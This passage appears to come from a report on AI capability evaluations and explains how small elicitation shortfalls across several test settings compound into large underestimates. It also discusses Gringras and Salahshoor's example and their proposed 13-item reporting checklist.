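Several small omissions could add up to a large gap. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance and their effects are independent, the model keeps 63% of it (0.95⁹). If each preserves 90%, it keeps 39%. In Gringras and Salahshoor's example, nine such steps reduce a software benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The example is rough, because they estimated six of the steps, and the three based on measured scores also involved switching to an older model.

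Most of these papers came from academic fields that use AI, not from teams testing for dangerous capabilities, so they provide little evidence of how well METR or the AI Security Institute follow their own rules. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, which journals and funders could require. The checklist would help readers judge a low score, but a researcher could complete every item after testing a weak model with no tools and a single plain prompt.
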